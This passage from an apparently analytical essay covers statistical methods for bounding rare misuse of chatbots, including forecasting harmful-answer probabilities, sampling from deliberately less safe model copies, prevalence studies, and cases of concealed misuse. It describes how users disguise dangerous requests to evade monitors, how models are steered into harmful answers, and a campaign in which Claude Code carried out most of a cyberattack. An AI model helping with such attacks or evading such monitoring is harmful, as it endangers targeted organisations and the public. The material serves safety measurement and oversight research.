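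For a fixed number of reviews, this largest value is lowest when W/n is the same in every group, as in a proportional sample. Any other split gives some group a smaller share of the reviews than of the traffic, which raises the bound. The table shows the result for the high-score group of one million conversations and the low-score group of 99 million.

| High-score conversations reviewed | Low-score conversations reviewed | Upper bound if reviewers find no cases | Conversations a day at this bound |
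|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 3.0 per million | 300 |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 3.7 per million | 371 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 5.9 per million | 594 |
| 1 million (all) | 1 million | 3.0 per million | 297 |
| 20,000 | 1.98 million | 1.5 per million | 150 |

In the fourth row, the company reads the entire high-score group, so it knows the group contains nothing dangerous. But that group is only 1% of the traffic, so the bound falls only from 300 a day to 297. In the last row, the company spreads the same two million reviews in proportion to traffic, and the bound is half as high.

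The same reasoning gives a bound for YouTube's method. If a share λ of the draws is made without regard to the score, every conversation has at least λ times its chance of selection in a simple random sample. If a sample of n conversations then contains no such use, the bound is at most 3/(λn). With λ at 10% and a million draws, that is 30 per million, ten times the bound from a simple random sample.

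Targeting is still the better way to find misuse, so a company that wants to stop misuse should read the high-score group first. If 50 conversations in a day were dangerous and 45 of them had high scores, reading the whole high-score group would reveal all 45, while a random sample of two million conversations would contain one dangerous conversation on average.

A company could get a much lower bound by assuming that most of the dangerous conversations receive high scores. Reading every high-scoring conversation would then work like a full scan with an imperfect detector, and the bound would depend on the score's sensitivity, which is hard to establish for the rarest uses.

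### Extrapolating from near misses

Forecasting can help researchers learn about events too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, by measuring how close those events came to happening. It estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, rather than how often a type of use occurs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request today may answer it on the thousandth attempt. Researchers can measure the probability of a harmful answer even when it is tiny.

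Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this number the *elicitation probability* of a request. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among many thousands of requests from a test on a few hundred. To do this, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest score grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to the larger number of requests.

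For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has one chance in 100 million (10⁻⁸) of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one chance in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. Under the straight-line rule, it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the forecast is one chance in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and one in ten for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen only harmless answers.

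In their misuse test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence with the instructions, because they could calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

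In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by a very large factor. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

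The direction of the errors matters for safety. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is good for a forecast, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so a company can't use these forecasts as 95% upper bounds.

Testing for a single sentence misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team generated 100 or 500 answers to each request and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in each one. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

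Many small probabilities can also add up. If request i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this probability, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test requests.

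The method relies on the test requests coming from the same distribution as the later ones. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote all the requests from the same prompt. Real users may change their wording when a request fails, or share wording that works. If one request in a million uses a trick unlike anything in the test set, the ten riskiest of 900 ordinary requests contain no information about it. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need a factor of about 100,000 to extrapolate from 1,000 test requests to a single day.

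### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

To make a forecast, researchers need each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeating the request takes many attempts, since 500 have only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show that testing a model once on each request can miss harmful answers that appear over many attempts. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it sampled words at random in the usual way, with 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

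To estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts, they deliberately make a less safe copy of the model. They record its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add a multiple of this difference while the model writes. The altered model gives harmful answers much more often. For each harmful answer y, they then calculate how likely the original model was to write exactly the same text, p(y), and how likely the altered one was, q(y). With k answers from the altered model, the estimate for the original is:

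r = (1/k) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the harmful answers

This technique, called *importance sampling*, applies the same inverse weighting as before to answers instead of conversations. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original would be 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is one in 10,000.

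The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to match its estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) go further and retrain the copy's weights to make the rare event more common. They tested over 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. On the older model GPT-2 Small, estimates from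 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for events rarer than one in ten million. The researchers chose artificial events so that they could check the true probabilities, and their largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters. It isn't yet clear how well the method would estimate the probability of dangerous advice from a leading model.

Importance sampling has a weakness similar to that of a risk score. If the original model can give two kinds of harmful answer, and the altered copy almost always gives the first, the estimate will usually leave out the second. When the second kind does appear, its weight is very large and the estimate jumps. Yang and colleagues add a penalty during training to keep the copy from drifting too far towards a few easily found answers.

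### Combining requests and answers

These methods estimate how a model responds to given requests. They don't show how often people make those requests, which is what usage sampling measures. The number of harmful answers depends on both:

harmful answers per day = N × s × r

Here N is the number of conversations a day, s is the share that contain a dangerous request, and r is the average chance of a harmful answer to such a request.

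Multiplying the two can give a much lower figure than sampling alone. Suppose a sample of a million conversations contains no dangerous requests, which bounds them at 300 a day, and tests show that the model answers one in 10,000 such requests harmfully. If the one-in-10,000 rate were exact, there would be at most 0.03 harmful answers a day, or 11 a year. To get the same bound by sampling only for harmful answers, the company would have to examine ten billion conversations and find none.

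But r has to be an average over the requests people actually make, and small differences in wording can enormously change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer went from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. In the example above, if 1% of dangerous requests had a wording that worked 19% of the time, the yearly total would rise from 11 to about 220.

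The two quantities can also move together. If somebody publishes a wording that works, r rises because more requests use it, and s probably rises because more people think it worth trying. A company that multiplied last month's s by last month's r would then underestimate the number of harmful answers, because both figures would be too low.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate both parts in one step by asking how often a randomly drawn input leads to a particular output. Their importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the output, and it did better than the alternatives on outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. But if it finds no such input, its estimate is likely to be zero. It also needs an exact mathematical description of how inputs are generated. Wu and Hilton used eight artificial input distributions,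 such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, but nobody has such a description for what people type into a chatbot.

A company has real conversations to draw on, and Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage. A company could sample conversations at random and estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each request, as well as checking the answer the user received. If the model had refused a dangerous request in the sample, the estimate would show whether it was nearly certain to refuse or had refused by chance. A sample with no dangerous requests would leave nothing to test, and s could still be as high as three per million.

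## What studies of rare use have measured

AI companies have published rates for a few worrying uses that occur in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations or messages. A use that occurred once a day among 100 million daily conversations would be 10,000 times rarer than the rarest of these. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the companies have mostly published counts of cases instead of rates. Their usage studies also generally leave out business customers.

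### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

In the best documented of these studies, Sharma and colleagues measured what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The screening model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions to keep a conversation if in doubt, and kept 110,233, or 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded these for each kind of distortion and for four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as a user in crisis. If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user returning to express regret about sending a message Claude had written. The study calls cases with such signs actualised.

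The table combines rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column is the approximate number of conversations each rate implies.

| Category | Prevalence (conversations) | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | 1 in 330 | 4,500 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1,140 |
| Severe value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
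| Actualised reality distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 720 |
| Actualised action distortion | 1 in 5,600 | 270 |
| Severe action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |
| Actualised value judgment distortion | None detected | 0 |

With this many conversations, chance variation is small. Severe reality distortion potential had a rate of 0.076%, with a 95% interval from about 0.072% to 0.081%. Sharma and colleagues report a rate of 0.018% for actualised action distortion, with an interval from 0.016% to 0.021%.

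These intervals don't account for the classifier's mistakes, which could be much larger. To check the grades, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 grades. Opus 4.5's grade was nearly always within one step of the person's, but matched it exactly only 74% of the time. Moderate reality distortion potential occurs in about one in 245 conversations, roughly five times as often as severe. If the model graded 5% of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the severe count.

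The problem is easiest to see in "authority projection", one of the rarest categories, in which a user treats the AI as a superior. Among 539 conversations the classifier placed in this category, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the AI call them "Master" or act as a servant. It is also the only category in the study where severe cases outnumber moderate ones, according to Anthropic's summary.

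Sharma and colleagues tested the screening model by running it and Opus 4.5 on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The screen dropped 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 classified as moderate or severe on any scale. But it dropped 78% of the user-rated conversations overall, compared with 93% of those in the main study. The two sets of conversations evidently differ a lot, so the share of relevant cases that the screen missed in the main study may be higher or lower than 12%.

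### What a count of zero was worth

The team detected no actualised value judgment distortion, such as a user coming to regret adopting Claude's view of right and wrong. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations puts an upper bound on the rate of two per million, or 200 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

This assumes that the classifiers would have recognised every case. If the screening model kept only 88% of true cases, the bound rises to 2.3 per million. The final check for signs of actual harm also covered only the roughly 7,900 conversations in which Opus 4.5 had found moderate or severe potential for this kind of distortion, so it would have missed any true case that Opus 4.5 had graded as mild.

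The sensitivity of the final check is unknown. Sharma and colleagues looked for real examples of actualised value judgment distortion but found none. For the other two kinds of actualised distortion, they found a handful among the rated conversations and adjusted the instructions until the model recognised them. The bound is 4.6 per million if the check catches half of the cases that reach it, and 23 per million if it catches 10%.

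The researchers argue that their checks for actualised distortion probably raise few false alarms, because otherwise they would have seen many while searching for examples. This argument is reasonable, but it gives no information about cases the checks missed.

The paper also reports that users gave below-average ratings to conversations with actualised value judgment distortion. These came from the separate set of rated conversations, so the classifier must have flagged some there. If those flags were correct, this kind of harm does occur, and the main sample either contained no cases by chance or contained cases that the system missed. If the flags were wrong, the classifier has not identified any real cases in either set.

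The bound is also weaker for any one model. Opus 4.5 handled about 12.6% of Claude.ai conversations that week, or about 188,000 in a sample of this size. If none of those were a case, the bound for Opus 4.5 would be 16 per million, before any correction for missed cases. Claude Opus 4 handled 0.06%, or about 900 conversations, so its bound, likewise with no cases, would be about 3,300 per million.

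None of these bounds applies to dangerous requests, because the screen's instructions listed jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and requests for harmful, illegal or dangerous content as reasons to exclude a conversation. They called for misuse to be flagged separately, but allowed only two labels, "exclude" and "review". A request for help with a weapon and a request to debug some code would both have been labelled "exclude". A third label would have given at least a rough count of misuse in 1.5 million conversations.

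### OpenAI's estimates for people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common three kinds of conversation were, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. The last column of the table multiplies the user rates by 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite for that month.

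| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rate per user is three to seven times the rate per message. For suicide, part of the difference comes from the definitions. The user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

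OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially, because the conversations are so rare that even small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. A footnote describes the trade-off between precision and recall (sensitivity) and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages would produce the same estimate even if there were no real cases. OpenAI's post gives no sample size, uncertainty interval or error rate for its prevalence estimates, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.01% is false alarms.

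OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, partly because real cases are so uncommon. Its automated grader rated the updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 8%. Multiplying 8% by 0.01% would therefore probably overestimate how often ChatGPT gives a bad answer to someone in this state.

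OpenAI's follow-up seven months later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives no new prevalence estimates, but it explains why a rate per conversation can be misleading. Someone might hint at a harmful purpose in one conversation and make a related request that looks harmless by itself in another. OpenAI now keeps short safety notes that carry this context from one conversation to the next. In May 2026 these covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the company said it might later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

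### Counts of dangerous requests

Published information about biological and cyber misuse rarely includes the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. "The cases we share here aren't typical misuse," the company said in a statement quoted by WDBO, an American radio station. The number of cases in such a report is therefore weak evidence of how common misuse is.

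Sometimes a company publishes the ratio between two uses instead of how often each occurs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for scams. That would be true if one message in 100 helped with a scam and three in 100 helped to identify one, or if both were 1,000 times rarer.

The share of requests that a safety filter blocks isn't a misuse rate either. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes retraining the biology filter for Fable 5, one of the company's Claude models, to block far fewer harmless requests. That change would have lowered the block rate even if the number of dangerous requests stayed the same.

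A newspaper investigation gives a rough idea of how rare requests about biological weapons may be. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons since the summer of 2025, and that some received step-by-step instructions. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July 2026, so the count covers about a year.

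Suppose 500 people each held one such conversation that year, on a service with 100 million conversations a day. The prevalence would be one in 73 million conversations. A random sample as large as the one in the disempowerment study would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one of them. If each person held ten such conversations, the chance would rise to 19%. The real prevalence could be much higher, because the count includes only people whom somebody noticed, but many of those 500 may have been curious or joking.

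Single conversations may be the wrong unit for measuring the use of AI to cause biological harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how OpenAI and outside experts mapped the ways someone might use AI for this purpose. They concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system, so OpenAI looks for patterns of prolonged malicious use. A sample of single conversations might include several from such a project, none of which looks dangerous on its own.

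### A search of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic has searched a much larger body of conversations for biological misuse, after finding a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the details from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to Claude without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges.

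Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model give harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations touched on knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

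If Sonnet 5 missed nothing, finding no cases in 133 million exchanges gives an upper bound of about one in 44 million exchanges, far lower than a sample of a million could give. But only 50,000 people produced those exchanges, so the bound per person is about one in 17,000. These people were contractors doing paid work, so neither bound applies to ordinary users.

The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point. Staff read a random sample of 30. If those 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none showed misuse, up to 34 of the 378 could still have been genuine misuse, at 95% confidence. The Next Web notes that, according to the risk report, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors' employers, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have had a ready excuse for asking about weapons.

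### Why these rates are near the limit

A prevalence of one in 10,000 is close to the lowest that a study of about a million conversations can measure well. At that prevalence, a sample of 1.5 million would contain about 150 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 16%. At one in 100,000, the sample would contain about 15 cases, and the margin would be roughly 50%. At one in a million, it would contain one or two.

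Detector errors become a problem sooner, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Human reviewers can remove the false alarms, but privacy rules may prevent them from reading the conversations. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, automated classifiers processed the conversations and no person read the originals.

There are also too few real examples to test a detector properly, as was the case for actualised value judgment distortion. A larger sample does not help much if nobody knows whether the detector would recognise a case.

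A catastrophic use might be many orders of magnitude rarer than anything in these studies. On a service with 100 million daily conversations, a limit of one case a day is four orders of magnitude below one in 10,000, and a limit of one case a year is about six and a half orders of magnitude below it. These limits are rates that someone might decide to tolerate, and the true rate could be higher or lower. If a use occurs once a day, a random sample of 1.5 million of that day's conversations has a 1.5% chance of including it.

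### Traffic outside the sample

Each of these figures covers only part of the use of a company's models. The disempowerment study and the three outside studies in Anthropic's 2026 pilot covered only consumer traffic, which leaves out business plans and the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. For its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. OpenAI's estimates for people in distress cover only ChatGPT and leave out products that other companies build with OpenAI's models.

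Some business customers also have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their conversations. A filter may still check a request as it arrives, but researchers can't sample it later.

Measured rates can vary greatly depending on which conversations are sampled. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. They found actualised reality distortion in about 1% of user-rated conversations in August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in their random sample from that December. They warn against comparing these two rates directly, because people choose which conversations to rate.

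Public collections of chats are a poor substitute for the missing traffic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset with more casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations.

The effect of missing traffic on a bound is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of traffic that the study could not sample, and b the upper bound for the rest. The overall prevalence p is a weighted average of the prevalence in the two parts:

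p = w × (prevalence in the unsampled part) + (1 − w) × (prevalence in the sampled part)

The prevalence in the sampled part is at most b. The study gives no information about the unsampled part, where the prevalence could in principle be as high as one. The worst-case bound is therefore:

w + (1 − w) × b

If the study misses 10% of the traffic and bounds the rest at three per million, the overall bound is 100,003 per million, or just over 10%. A larger sample barely helps, because even if the bound on the sampled traffic fell to zero, the overall bound would still be 10%. To bound the overall prevalence at one in a million, a company would have to be able to sample all but one in a million conversations.

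Nobody thinks that all business traffic is dangerous, so a safety argument will normally assume something less extreme. Suppose dangerous use is at most R times as common in the unsampled part as in the sampled part. The overall bound is then:

b × (1 − w + wR)

The table shows the results when b is three per million.

| Share of traffic not sampled | Bound if R = 10 | Bound if R = 100 | Bound if R = 1,000 | Worst case |
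|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 per million | 6 per million | 33 per million | 10,003 per million |
| 10% | 5.7 per million | 33 per million | 303 per million | 100,003 per million |
| 50% | 17 per million | 152 per million | 1,502 per million | 500,002 per million |

If the two parts were equally dangerous, R would be one and the bound would stay at three per million. But the sample can't show what R is. Business customers may screen their own users, which would lower R. People who want to avoid scrutiny may look for a service that keeps no records, which would raise it.

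A company may not know w. The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters for contractors also turned off the logging, so the flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. When Anthropic assessed the risk from its models in February 2026, it did not consider this traffic. If each exchange counts as a conversation, the 133 million exchanges would be about 0.4% of eleven months' traffic on a service with 100 million conversations a day. That alone would add about 4,000 per million to the worst-case bound. Anthropic could close this gap afterwards because it still had the transcripts, but it wrote in its report, as quoted by The Next Web, that other, similar problems are now more likely to exist.

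The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, normally sees neither the conversations nor how many there are. It therefore can't calculate w, which could be close to one if most people run the model themselves. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can reasonably ignore this traffic when it argues that its own service is safe, but not when it argues that a kind of misuse is rare in the world, since people who want dangerous help may be using a model that nobody monitors.

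## Users who hide their purpose and cases found by investigation

Someone who wants dangerous help has a reason to make the request look ordinary. Suppose a detector misses the 99% of dangerous conversations that are well disguised and catches 90% of the rest. If it flags nothing in a sample of a million conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as 333 per million. If nobody disguised their requests, the upper limit would be 3.3 per million. The sample doesn't show which limit applies.

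Investigators catch some users who hide their purpose, usually by following a lead through whole accounts. Their reports prove that such users exist but don't show how many there are.

### Why concealment is not ordinary detector error

Someone who wants help with a weapon wants to evade the detector and can change what they write to do so, whereas a medical test usually misses an infection because of something like a poor swab. The detector's sensitivity can therefore fall even if the detector stays the same. The number of confirmed cases then falls, as it would if people had stopped trying.

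The measured sensitivity is probably too high, because the real cases available for testing come disproportionately from people careless enough to be caught.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because more skilled people can get help in conversations that look harmless. If so, detectors are best at catching the people least able to do damage. The average harm per use, h, would then be higher among the users that detectors miss, and a bound on prevalence that covers only open requests would leave out much of the expected harm.

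The report also describes an Iranian operator who was building surveillance software. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was less clear from individual requests. These results measure refusals rather than detection, but a detector that reads one conversation at a time has the same difficulty.

In its paper on Clio, Anthropic acknowledges that the tool cannot definitively determine a user's intentions. Clio may miss misuse if a user misstates their intent to the model or spreads a project over several companies' models. Anthropic lists this as a fundamental limitation, unlike mistakes in summaries, which better models might fix.

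Sometimes the purpose isn't in the conversation. Much of the knowledge that could help make a biological weapon could also help make a vaccine. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Those researchers had no malicious intent, so even a perfect reader of their conversations would have found none.

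People can also move to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic describes how staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. A usage study of Fable alone would have shown the attempts stop. If the sample doesn't cover the new service, even the most sensitive detector won't find the user there.

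### Splitting users into open and concealed groups

Let c be the share of dangerous conversations in which the user conceals the purpose. If the detector's sensitivity is Se_open for open conversations and Se_hidden for concealed ones, its overall sensitivity is

Se = (1 − c) × Se_open + c × Se_hidden

The upper bound from a clean sample of n conversations is still about 3/(n × Se). The table shows this bound, per million conversations, for a sample of one million and a detector that catches 90% of open cases.

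| Share of dangerous conversations that are concealed | Detector catches 10% of these | Detector catches 1% of these | Detector catches none of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| 99% | 28 | 159 | 333 |
| 100% | 30 | 300 | No bound |

A company that tests its detector only on cases where users don't hide their purpose will measure a sensitivity of 90% and use the top row, even though the sample contains no information about which row is right.

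Very different numbers of dangerous conversations can produce the same number of confirmed cases. Suppose the company scans a full day's traffic and confirms 90 cases, using a detector that catches 90% of open cases and 1% of concealed ones. There might have been 100 open cases and no concealed ones. But 50 open cases and 4,500 concealed ones would also give 90 confirmed cases on average, and so would 9,000 concealed cases and no open ones. Scanning a year of similar traffic would multiply all these counts by 365, and the company still couldn't tell which combination was right.

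Economists call this *partial identification*. The data and some credible assumptions limit a quantity to a range, and only another assumption or a different kind of data can narrow that range. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the idea to Illinois early in the pandemic, when the state had tested only about 0.5% of its population. Without assumptions about the untested 99.5%, the highest and lowest possible infection rates were at least 99.5 percentage points apart.

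They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since most tests went to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Under these assumptions, the infection rate in Illinois on 6 April 2020 could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 51.7%. They thought even this wide range was more informative than a single figure based on assumptions that nobody could justify.

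An AI company could similarly assume that unflagged conversations are no more likely to be dangerous than flagged ones. The earlier detector's daily flags included 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Even if reviewers recognise every dangerous conversation among the flags, the company can conclude only that no more than about 900 per million conversations are dangerous, or 90,000 a day. Few people would dispute the assumption, but this limit is far too high to support a safety argument.

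A tighter bound needs a stronger assumption. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recommends assuming limits on a test's sensitivity and on how selective the testing was. One advantage is that researchers can state these limits without first assuming much about prevalence. If a company could show that its detector catches at least 10% of concealed cases, the bound would be at most 30 per million, whatever the value of c.

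That 10% has to come from outside the sample, and it is hard to measure if the people who label the test cases also make mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that comparing a test with another imperfect test often gives only a range for the first test's sensitivity. That uncertainty carries over into the range for prevalence.

### Using two detectors to estimate what both missed

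Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. A company can try the same method, called *capture-recapture*, with two detectors that look for dangerous accounts.

Suppose the first detector finds 40 accounts and the second finds 50, with 20 accounts on both lists. After confirming them all, the company has this table:

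| | Second detector finds the account | Second detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First detector finds the account | 20 | 20 |
| First detector misses it | 30 | Unknown |

The first detector found 20 of the second detector's 50 accounts, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all dangerous accounts, then its 40 accounts are 40% of the total, which must be 100:

total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The company has seen 70 different accounts, so the estimate implies that both detectors missed another 30.

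This calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that an account the second detector finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the first. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, explains that estimating a total requires some assumption of this kind. Without it, the two lists contain no information about the accounts missing from both.

Now suppose there are another 900 dangerous accounts whose users conceal their purpose so well that neither detector can find the accounts. The first detector still finds 40 accounts and the second still finds 50, with 20 found by both, so the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 1,000. The method estimates how many accounts the detectors could have found but missed by chance, and leaves out any that neither could find.

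The strength of the dependence between detectors can be expressed as an odds ratio θ, which is 1 if they are independent. In this example, the number of accounts that both missed is 30θ, so

total = 70 + 30θ

The total is 130 if θ is 2, 370 if θ is 10, and 1,000 if θ is 31, as in the example with 900 invisible accounts. All of these values fit the three known numbers perfectly, so no statistical test can distinguish between them.

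Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that capture-recapture estimates always depend on an untestable assumption, and illustrate this with estimates of civilian casualties in the Kosovo war. Adding a third or fourth list lets researchers allow for some kinds of dependence between lists, but they still need an untestable assumption. If researchers can't justify one for their data, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend that they produce no estimate. That advice seems right for concealed users of a language model, because the reason one detector misses them is likely to make another miss them too.

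The estimate can also be far too high. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) ran two detectors for abusive behaviour towards chatbots on 1.5 million user messages. One matched words and phrases, and the other was a moderation system's harassment signal. Both detectors flagged only about 7% of the messages that at least one flagged. If the lists of 40 and 50 accounts overlapped that little, they would share six accounts and the estimate would be 333.

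But the two detectors partly detected different things. The word list picked up demanding language and attempts to override the model's rules, which a harassment detector often wouldn't count as abuse. A small overlap can therefore mean that many cases remain hidden, or that the two detectors measure different behaviour. False alarms that reviewers don't remove have a similar effect, because they tend to lengthen each detector's list without adding much to the overlap.

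### Four documented cases

Investigations provide the clearest evidence that some users conceal misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

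Each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long, then spent ten days tracing its extent and banning accounts as it identified them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or how many accounts the group used. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so any work with other models would be missing from its report.

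A far larger operation involved *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic traced the accounts through technical records and, in some cases, through other companies that had seen the same activity on their services. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but doesn't say how long any of the three campaigns lasted.

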